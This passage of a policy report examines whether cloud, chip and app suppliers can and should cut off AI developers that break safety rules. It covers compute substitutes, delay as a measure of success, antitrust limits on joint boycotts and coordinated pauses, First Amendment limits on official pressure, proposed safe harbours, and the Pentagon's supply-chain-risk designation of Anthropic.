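The central estimate is close to the assumed rate, but the range is wide enough to make one ban almost three times as effective as another. Methods have also changed since 2023. Marin, an open research project, recently replaced its standard design with a "mixture of experts", which uses only part of the model for each token. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that this made training 6.7 times as efficient in theory and 3.6 times in practice. Other developers already used this idea, so neither number is an annual rate for the field. Marin measured the smaller gain on TPU v4 chips, which Google introduced in 2021, and an excluded developer stuck with old chips may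 likewise miss part of the benefit of new methods.

Falling compute requirements also matter for small distributed runs, which may never catch up with the leading developers but can reach a fixed level of ability more easily every year. Covenant-72B used 1/210 of 10^26 FLOP. If the largest internet runs grew only fivefold a year and the requirement fell 2.8-fold a year, those runs could match in about two years what 10^26 FLOP could achieve in early 2026. Losses from splitting the work would add some months. For a government worried about a specific ability, such as designing a pathogen, this estimate therefore matters more than how far distributed projects trail the leading laboratories.

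### Delay as the measure of success

With substitutes like these, hardly any exclusion will stop a determined developer for good, so it is fairer to judge an exclusion by how long it delays the developer in reaching a given ability. Losing model access causes a delay of a few months at most, but losing the supply of new chips could set back a developer that wants to stay at the front of the industry by several years.

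Delay is useful if defenders use the extra time. AISI calls the gap between closed and open models a "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If defenders fixed 15% of the remaining serious flaws in their software each month, 61% would remain after three months and 32% after seven. If they fix nothing, the delay only postpones the attacks. The delay is also wasted if another developer is about to release an equally dangerous model that nobody is trying to stop.

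Short delays can be enough when a deadline is near. A developer that had to postpone a release from December 2026 to January 2027 would come under New York's reporting rules. A few weeks might also give an outside laboratory time to run a missing safety test. If a product harms its users every day, as a badly designed AI companion might, each month offline prevents that month's harm, unless its users move to something worse.

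Delay can also cancel the reward for breaking a rule. If a developer skips its tests to release a model three months early, the expected delay from being cut off has to be more than three months. In the earlier example with five cloud companies, the chance of both detection and complete refusal was 0.47, so the cut-off itself would have to delay the developer by at least 6.4 months. Finding a new cluster of 32,000 chips might take that long. Losing access to Claude would delay the developer much less, because its engineers would have to use tools about three months older, but its own models would be unaffected.

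A delay may do harm if it makes the developer more reckless. A laboratory that has lost six months to an exclusion may try to make up the time by skipping the next set of tests as well. Suppliers can reduce that temptation by making renewed access conditional on the tests, so that skipping them loses more time than it saves.

### Whether exclusion builds rival suppliers

Critics of exclusion argue that it backfires because customers who can't buy from one supplier turn to another, and their money helps that supplier catch up. China's chip industry is the usual example. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that American controls had been a failure and that his company's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. By October he put it at zero. Huang was campaigning for permission to sell, but Chinese chip companies' financial results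 support part of his argument. Cambricon, which designs AI chips and had lost money for years, increased its revenue more than 40-fold in the first half of 2025 and made a profit. Without the controls, many of its customers would presumably have bought from Nvidia.

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before it lost access to them. It set up a national semiconductor fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips an official goal the following year. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, was already producing 7-nanometre-class chips by July 2022, three months before the first American controls on AI chips. The controls later gave this programme more customers and greater urgency.

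The lost years have also hurt Chinese industry. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. Without ASML's best machines, SMIC has improved slowly since 2022. TSMC unknowingly made more than two million of the processor dies for Huawei's Ascend chips, on orders that came through an intermediary, so Huawei's early growth is weaker evidence of what Chinese factories can do than it seems. If exclusion had helped Chinese AI developers overall, they would not be so short of compute, and Xi Jinping would have had little reason to ask for looser controls.

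Denying access hurts the excluded customer at once, while the rival suppliers it encourages may need ten years to become competitive. A coalition that mainly fears the next three years of AI development could reasonably accept that tradeoff, but one that hopes to enforce safety rules for decades should worry about it more.

How much a ban backfires also depends on what suppliers withhold. A ban on finished chips gives local manufacturers a protected market, while a ban on chip-making machines and memory makes it harder for them to supply it. Banning the chips but selling the machines would help a rival industry most. A temporary ban on one laboratory for skipping a safety test would help it much less, because no laboratory buys enough chips to support a new manufacturer. Few investors would build a factory for a customer that might return to Nvidia in six months.

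When a supplier bans a developer, its other customers will notice and may look for a second supplier in case they are next. They may not come back. When the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in 2026, few orders arrived, partly because Beijing was steering companies towards domestic chips. A threat to withhold Nvidia's chips would have little effect on former customers that aren't ordering them.

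## What the law allows suppliers to do

A company acting on its own can usually refuse to serve any customer. The US Supreme Court recognised this freedom in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), a case about a soap maker that told shops it would stop supplying any that cut its prices. A seller may announce its conditions and then drop customers who ignore them. A cloud company could similarly drop developers that skip safety tests. The law is much stricter when suppliers agree on whom to refuse, or when officials threaten them into refusing.

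### A supplier acting alone

The supplier's own contract is usually the main constraint. Amazon's standard cloud agreement lets it close an account for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately for certain breaches. Parler sued after Amazon dropped it in January 2021, claiming it was owed 30 days' notice. A federal judge in Seattle declined to order Amazon to restore service because the agreement also allowed immediate suspension. A laboratory that commits billions of dollars to a provider can presumably negotiate better protection. If its contract limits termination to listed grounds, the provider can terminate it for skipping a safety test only if that ground was in the contract before the laboratory skipped the test.

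Banks have less freedom to refuse customers. In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to act against banks that refuse customers because of their political or religious beliefs, or that refuse lawful businesses for political reasons. A developer that had broken only a voluntary norm would still be a lawful business, and could argue that a bank that refused it over safety did so for political reasons.

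A monopolist occasionally has to deal with a competitor. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three of the four ski mountains in Aspen ended a joint lift pass with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell that competitor tickets even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, partly because giving up profitable sales suggested that it wanted to hurt a rival. The Court has since said that the case is close to the limit of such liability. No American cloud company has a monopoly, but Nvidia might. A supplier enforcing a safety rule also gives up profitable sales, so it would need evidence of its real motive, such as a published rule that it had applied to its business partners too.

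Dominant firms have wider duties in Europe, where Article 102 of the EU's main treaty prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. Hilti, a dominant maker of nail guns, refused to supply cartridges to customers who might use them with other companies' nails, which it said were dangerous. In 1991 an EU court rejected this defence because Britain had safety laws and authorities to enforce them. The court said Hilti should have complained to those authorities instead of trying to remove the nails from the market itself. This reasoning is less persuasive when no authority will act. But the European Commission now has powers over general-purpose AI models, so a dominant supplier would struggle to claim that no authority could act.

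A 2025 ruling is more favourable to suppliers. Google had kept an Italian energy company's car-charging app off Android Auto, its system for car dashboards. The EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company that has opened a platform to outside apps may have to admit an app even if it could survive without the platform. But the company may refuse an app that would compromise the platform's security. Apple or Google could more easily use that exception against an app that attacks phones than against a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

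### Group boycotts in American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds, including price-fixing and some group boycotts, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification.

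American dress designers of the 1930s had no copyright in their designs, so competitors could legally copy them. Members of the Fashion Originators' Guild agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies. The Guild sent inspectors into shops, held tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy, and fined members who supplied a blacklisted shop. More than 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, many under threat. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled the scheme illegal and said it would have been illegal even if copying had violated state law. The Guild's powers to detect breaches, judge them and punish holdouts help exclusion deter, but they counted against the Guild in court because they showed that a private group had taken over the work of government.

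Excluding a single small company can also be illegal. Klor's, an appliance shop in San Francisco, accused a department store next door of persuading manufacturers and distributors not to supply Klor's. The defendants replied that hundreds of other shops sold appliances, so customers had lost nothing. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), the Supreme Court let the case proceed, holding that a group boycott isn't lawful just because its victim is too small to matter to the economy. The Court later confined this strict rule to agreements that include direct competitors.

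The closest precedent for AI safety testing is *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). An industry association tested gas burners and gave a seal of approval to those it considered safe. Radiant twice failed to get the seal, and gas companies then refused to supply gas for its burners. Radiant alleged that the tests were not objective and that its competitors had influenced them. The Supreme Court held that the refusal to supply gas was an illegal boycott if these allegations were true.

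*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) gave private groups more room to enforce their own rules. About 100 office-supply shops jointly owned a wholesaler and expelled one member without notice, explanation or a hearing. A lower court had ruled the expulsion automatically illegal because the procedure was unfair. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that the rule of reason applied unless the group had market power or controlled something its members needed to compete. The expelled shop could still buy from the wholesaler and had lost only its share of the profits. A group is therefore not required to provide a fair procedure, and providing one is not a complete defence, but a hearing and an appeal would help it show that its rule was reasonable.

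### A pact among three cloud companies

Suppose Amazon, Microsoft and Google agree to refuse service to any developer that trains a very large model without running certain safety tests. The three companies compete, they hold most of the market, and a developer without its own data centre must rent compute to train such a model. Under *Northwest*, these facts favour treating the agreement as illegal per se. The companies would reply that courts should hesitate to condemn an unfamiliar arrangement without examining it, and a judge might agree.

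Suppliers could still lose under the rule of reason. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) doubts that courts would accept the argument that competition itself is too dangerous for a particular industry, but he thinks catastrophic risks to outsiders might persuade some judges to be more lenient.

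A successful plaintiff recovers three times its loss and can collect the full amount from any one member of the conspiracy. In the earlier deterrence example, losing all compute cost the developer $1 billion, so each cloud company would risk paying $3 billion for refusing one customer.

Courts also have reason to distrust safety claims. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a national building code. They packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their own recruits and won the vote 394 to 390. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that they could be liable under antitrust law. An expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The three cloud companies would be especially open to suspicion because they develop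 AI models themselves or own part of companies that do.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Companies can defend an agreement if it brings improvements that consumers share, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. Publishing criteria, allowing appeals and setting an end date would help suppliers defend a joint refusal. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines also accept agreements that only ensure compliance with precise requirements in a binding international treaty. No such treaty on AI safety exists, but one would make it much safer for European suppliers to refuse service together.

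| Arrangement | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| Each cloud company writes its own rule and enforces it alone | Low |
| The companies adopt similar rules without agreeing to | Low, unless a plaintiff finds evidence of a secret agreement |
| An independent laboratory publishes test results and each company decides what to do | Fairly low, but higher if the companies control the laboratory |
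| The companies agree to refuse the same developers | High |
| A valid federal law requires them to refuse | Very low |

The independent laboratory is probably the best option without new legislation. Its results could lead the companies to make more similar decisions, as the deterrence formula requires, without agreeing to anything. But the companies would have to avoid discussing what to do about a particular developer, and each would still be free to serve it.

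### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in *Coordinated pausing* (2023) that raises the same problem among developers. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. Other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models and withhold related research. The developers investigate the danger and add safeguards, then resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

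The proposal has four versions, and the legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure alone, there is no agreement to challenge. A contract to pause is the riskiest version, because Felstead thinks a court could treat it as a pact among competitors to restrict output, which is normally illegal per se. In a third version, each developer separately hires the same auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports that any of them has failed. This is easier to defend, but one company's failure could still stop its competitors' work. A pause required by law would not violate antitrust law.

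A pause is more likely to hold if developers can verify that others have stopped and punish those that haven't. But Felstead points out that notification duties, verification and penalties are also evidence of an agreement. A supplier boycott to punish defectors would add another risk, because a developer that had never joined the pause could sue over the lost service.

Customers may sue too. On September 18, 2026, four consumers brought a class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products, allegedly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint relies on public statements and contains no leaked documents. It cites a statement by Anthropic's chief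 executive, Dario Amodei, that some safety discussions would need an antitrust waiver, and one by OpenAI's Sam Altman that his company would not wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs argue that asking for permission proves the companies knew the risk. If that argument succeeds, companies will have a reason to stop discussing safety cooperation openly, and outsiders will find it harder to tell whether such cooperation is genuine.

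### Nvidia's conditions on its customers

A chip company can influence who gets compute without making an agreement with its competitors. In July 2026 Nvidia launched a programme in which it sells chips to smaller cloud companies, guarantees to rent any capacity they can't resell, and takes a share of their revenue. The first two deals covered up to 210,000 chips. In August the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia had told some participants to lease the chips only to customers it approved, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. Nvidia also preferred them to spread capacity over several small AI firms instead of one large one.

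Some partners objected, and Nvidia employees worried about antitrust scrutiny and about how far the company could dictate its customers' business. The newspaper said Nvidia had paused some deals. Nvidia disputed this, replying that the programme was "still in place and continues to evolve", but didn't address the condition on customers. No regulator had opened an inquiry by August 28, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026).

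*Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) describes another condition. In November the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies, by word of mouth, that under new contracts they must sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report.

American courts judge this kind of agreement between a supplier and its customer under the rule of reason, so it is legally much safer than a pact among the cloud companies. The legal risk would rise if Nvidia used its approval to punish companies that bought other firms' chips, or to favour AI developers it had invested in. A safety condition would be easier to defend if it were written down and applied to everyone. A refused developer would then also know what it had to fix.

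Nvidia would have to be careful about how it persuaded cloud providers to refuse a developer. In the 1990s, Toys "R" Us asked toy makers to stop selling certain toys to discount warehouse clubs. Each maker was reluctant to lose those sales unless the others did the same, so the retailer passed assurances between them. In 2000, a federal appeals court upheld a finding that this had created a boycott among the toy makers. Nvidia would risk the same result if it promised each cloud provider that its rivals would also refuse the developer, even though a reluctant provider would want that promise most.

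### Pressure from officials

An official who has no power to punish a developer may threaten its suppliers instead. In June 2015 Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard about Backpage, a website that carried ads for sex. He had already lost a lawsuit against Craigslist over similar ads. His letters demanded that the card companies stop serving such sites and hinted that the companies could be liable for money laundering. Both cut off Backpage within days.

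In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), a federal appeals court held that Dart had probably violated the First Amendment by threatening Visa and Mastercard to suppress speech. Visa said it hadn't felt threatened, but the timing and wording of the letters convinced the court otherwise. Dart remained free to criticise Backpage and to ask others to shun it, as long as he didn't imply that he would punish them. The order bound only him, so Visa and Mastercard did not have to resume business with Backpage. A developer could win a similar case and still have no way to take payments.

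The Supreme Court confirmed the principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo regulated banks and insurers in New York. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), after a school shooting in 2018 she told executives at Lloyd's, an insurance market, that she would overlook other violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also sent letters urging the companies she regulated to review their ties to the NRA. The Court ruled unanimously that this conduct, if the allegations were true, violated the First Amendment. Some of the NRA's insurance programmes were illegal, but while an official may enforce the law, she may not use it to punish a group's views.

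The Court did not decide whether the allegations were true. An appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Proving a link between an official's words and a supplier's decision can also be difficult. Weeks after *Vullo*, the Court dismissed a case against federal officials who had pressed social networks to remove posts, because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the pressure had caused the removals they complained about.

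These rulings protect expression, but it is unclear how far they protect AI developers. A developer that loses its cloud account for skipping a safety test has a weaker claim than one that loses it because its chatbot offended an official. Courts have treated publishing computer code as speech, so a group that releases open weights might have a reasonable case. In May 2025 a federal judge hearing a lawsuit against Character.AI, an AI companion service, was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Anthropic made a First Amendment claim when it challenged the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

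The three senators who urged Apple and Google to remove Grok probably acted lawfully, because individual senators can't penalise a company. A state attorney general who enforces an AI law against a cloud provider would have to be more careful when discussing one of the provider's customers.

### How a statute or order changes the analysis

If Congress required cloud companies to refuse developers that skip safety tests, the companies would be obeying a law rather than conspiring in breach of antitrust law. They would not have that protection if an official had only encouraged them privately. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld oil companies' convictions for fixing prices, even though the companies said federal officials had known about and approved their programme. An informal request to cut off a developer can therefore expose the suppliers to an antitrust claim, and it can also expose the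 official to a First Amendment claim.

A state can also shield companies from federal antitrust law, but only if it clearly adopts the policy and supervises how they carry it out. Practising dentists controlled North Carolina's dental board, which sent letters telling other businesses to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied the board this protection because the state had not supervised it. A state AI board run by cloud companies would also need state supervision to be protected.

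An American order wouldn't protect a supplier everywhere. A 2021 Chinese law lets Chinese companies sue those that carry out foreign measures Beijing considers discriminatory, so a supplier with a large business in China might have to choose which country's law to break. A court can also strike down an order that exceeds the government's powers.

American antitrust law generally protects suppliers that lobby the government together for a mandatory rule, even when they hope to hurt a competitor. The three cloud companies could therefore ask Congress to ban a reckless developer from every cloud, although they couldn't safely agree to impose that ban themselves.

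### Proposed safe harbours

A safe harbour is a set of conditions under which companies know that their cooperation is lawful. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research ventures some protection. Courts must judge these ventures under the rule of reason, and those that notify the authorities pay only actual damages if they lose. The act could cover joint safety tests, but it excludes agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their products. Felstead suggests amending it to allow safety pauses that are limited in time and open to review.

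The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. In 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover, and the FTC listed "conditional dealing with competitors" as a possible topic. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, wants safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Provides Comprehensive Analysis of Competitor Collaborations to FTC and DOJ* urges the agencies not to create any safe harbours. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, but an answer may take months. Neither an answer nor a guideline stops private plaintiffs or states from suing.

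Cybersecurity offers a precedent for an antitrust exemption. In 2014 the antitrust agencies assured companies that antitrust law should not prevent them from sharing information about attacks, but Congress still thought it necessary to pass an exemption the next year. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for a similar law on AI. It reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have avoided even discussing how to counter distillation. Its authors advised on the bill they recommend.

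The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill by Schiff and Banks (2026), proposes two exemptions. Companies could share information about listed dangers, such as AI that helps to build biological weapons or escapes human control. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce those dangers, if they notified the Justice Department first. The bill says that the exemption for sharing information doesn't permit boycotts, but it doesn't say this about the exemption for agreements to delay or limit AI.

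Read literally, the second exemption might cover cloud companies that jointly refuse to host a dangerous training run. But a court could decide that Congress meant to exempt only developers that delay their own models. The cloud companies would also have to prove that they acted almost entirely to reduce a listed danger, which would be hard if the developer competed with them. Showing that the developer skipped a test would not be enough unless they could connect it to such a danger. The government could still obtain an injunction if the refusal was likely to increase the overall risk, for example by driving the developer to a less secure provider.

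The proposal has backing from both parties. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to attach an antitrust exemption to defence legislation, and Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* contains similar text. The administration has been less receptive. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for both regulation and exemptions. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the administration's suspicion that the companies want protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

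Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a statutory exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One preferred guidance because agencies can update it more easily than Congress can amend a law as the technology develops. But that flexibility would make guidance less useful to a supplier deciding whether to refuse service, since a developer could sue years later, after a new administration had withdrawn the guidance.

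## Who should decide that a developer is excluded

Before suppliers can refuse to serve a rogue developer, someone has to decide that it broke a rule and that the breach is serious enough to justify cutting it off. American law mostly leaves a supplier free to decide this alone. It is less clear that suppliers should have this freedom when their refusal could put a company out of business or deprive a country of a service.

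### The case for leaving it to suppliers

Private companies can act quickly. A cloud provider can pause a training run the day it finds a breach, whereas a regulator has to investigate, write an order and give the developer time to comply. A supplier's contract also applies across borders. Apple could have removed Grok from its store in nearly every country at once, but Italy's data-protection authority could act against DeepSeek only in Italy. And a supplier can act under its existing terms of service, without waiting for new legislation.

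Defenders of private refusal can also point out that one company's decision is seldom final. If Amazon misjudges a developer, Google or Oracle can take the customer. Forcing Amazon to keep serving a developer it considers dangerous would make it take part in whatever harm followed.

This defence weakens as exclusion becomes more effective, because a developer with no supplier left cannot escape a mistaken decision by going to a competitor. A single card network or browser maker can leave a developer in that position. The more complete an exclusion is, the more the developer needs a way to contest it.

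### Why suppliers make doubtful judges

In August 2017 Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, stopped protecting a neo-Nazi website called the Daily Stormer. He told his staff that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to throw the site off the internet, and added, "No one should have that power." Few people missed the site, but the public hadn't chosen Prince and couldn't remove him, and his objection applies to any cut-off.

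Private decisions can also stay secret, as Apple's threat to remove Grok did for about three months. Other developers cannot learn what a rule requires from a decision they never hear about, and the excluded developer cannot check whether its competitors were treated the same way.

Mistakes may also go uncorrected. A customer that is wrongly suspended, as Railway was by Google Cloud, can usually claim only what its contract allows. Amazon's standard cloud agreement limits Amazon's liability to what the customer paid for the affected service in the previous 12 months. A start-up that spends $2 million a year on computing and earns $20 million from it could lose its whole business and recover at most $2 million.

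The companies with the most power to exclude AI developers also compete with them or have money at stake in them.

| Company | What it could withhold | Its own models | Tie to another developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cloud computing | Nova, Ergo | Owns part of Anthropic |
| Google | Cloud computing, processors, app store | Gemini | Owns part of Anthropic |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing, GitHub | MAI | Owns about 27% of OpenAI |
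| Nvidia | Chips | Nemotron | Agreed to invest in Anthropic |
| SpaceX | Rented computing | Grok | Rents machines to Anthropic and Google |

Even an honest investigation by one of these companies could distort competition. To check whether a developer had tested a model properly, Google would need to see the test results, which might reveal what an unreleased rival to Gemini can do. All five companies are American, so a developer in Brazil or Kenya would have to accept the judgement of firms that its own government has little influence over.

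### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

An elected government has a mandate that these companies lack, but it can also use exclusion for the wrong purpose. In 2026 the Trump administration tried to cut Anthropic off from federal agencies and military contractors. Anthropic had broken no AI safety rule but had refused to drop two of its own safety limits.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the dispute in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous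 warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second that it was too valuable to lose.

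Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the Pentagon, and Anthropic runs Claude on their machines. Read literally, the announcement would have cut Anthropic off from its computing power and many of its customers. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the ban on commercial activity.

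Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3 under two procurement laws. A 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, while a 2018 law defines risk more broadly. Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each law in a different court, and filed both cases on March 9.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 26 | A federal judge in California blocks the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the 2010 law |
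| April 8 | The federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
| August 27 | The California judge rules that the measures were unlawful |
| September 3 | The Pentagon replies that Anthropic is still a designated risk |
| September 25 | The Washington court upholds the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

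The exclusion affected Anthropic's business before the first ruling. More than 100 business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

### What the two sides argued

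The Pentagon's reasons came mainly from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. He warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

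A broader argument about who should be in charge lay behind these concerns. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". AFPI, a think tank close to the administration, argued in court that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. This is the strongest objection to private gatekeeping, applied to Anthropic, which was using its control over a product to limit what an elected government could do with it.

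Anthropic replied that its limits reflected what Claude could do safely. It considered Claude too unreliable to make lethal decisions without human control, and thought AI allowed a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere, but Anthropic objected to a punishment that went much further than losing the contract.

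Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, agreed with Anthropic on nearly every claim. Michael had dated his memorandum March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it could not reach, change or shut down a model already running on Pentagon systems, and stopped arguing that Anthropic could. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about their contract negotiations, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public.

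The Washington court saw the dispute differently from the start. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, the D.C. Circuit weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The judges noted that the Pentagon had not stopped contractors from using Claude in work for other customers, so the ban was much narrower than the one Hegseth had announced. They also mentioned signs that the publicity had helped Anthropic, whose app had risen to second place in the App Store.

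The same three judges decided the case in September. Two of them held that a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 law without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that they took "manipulate", a word in the definition, to mean just skilful control. Anthropic's inability to alter a deployed model did not change the result, because the Pentagon would need new versions and Anthropic shapes each one in training. The majority also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of Anthropic's views on regulation.

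Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as targeting deceptive sabotage, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's terms and being labelled a threat.

The two courts disagree more about motive than about the statutes. The Washington majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law. Lin's account of the motive is more convincing, because it explains why the Pentagon announced a punishment before writing down its reasons and kept negotiating with a supposed saboteur. But the majority's reading of the 2018 law has wider consequences. Any AI company that trains its models to refuse certain requests is skilfully controlling what they do, so the label could fit every developer with safeguards, and a developer that let the military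 use its models for anything would be less likely to receive it.

### Where the case stood in December

Michael wrote on September 3 that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026)). His statement was consistent with Lin's judgment, which had not affected the designation under the 2018 law. In October Anthropic told the full Washington court that the panel's ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

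Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full D.C. Circuit often corrects panels that side with the executive. He counted three major examples since 2018 and expected the court to take this case too. It had not decided by November 20, so Anthropic entered December with one designation struck down and the other apparently still in force.

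Anthropic could make the government justify its decision to a judge because the First Amendment and the constitutional right to due process bind governments. They don't bind companies, so if Amazon had closed Anthropic's account for the same reason, without pressure from officials, Anthropic would have had little to rely on except its contract. The case suggests that either a government or a private provider may cut off a company whose safety limits are stricter than its customers want.

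The Pentagon also disliked depending on a supplier that could refuse it. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* reports that Michael promised in May that the department would "never again" rely on a single AI model. Governments with far less choice of supplier have drawn the same conclusion.

### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Americans who provided him with services risked penalties. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

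Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. But it acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the court's sanctioned official. This wording leaves open whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him. Both accounts could be largely true if he lost his email while Microsoft went on serving everyone else at the court.

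Whoever disconnected Khan did so because of an American order on which the court's 125 member states had no vote. The order had nothing to do with how Khan used Microsoft's software. A foreign AI developer could likewise lose a supplier without breaking any of the supplier's rules.

European institutions responded by looking for alternatives. Later in 2025 the court chose to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. Denmark's digital ministry and the German state of Schleswig-Holstein were also moving away from Microsoft's office programs. Microsoft had promised in April to fight in court any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. That promise gives customers some protection, but they could still lose service if Microsoft lost the case.

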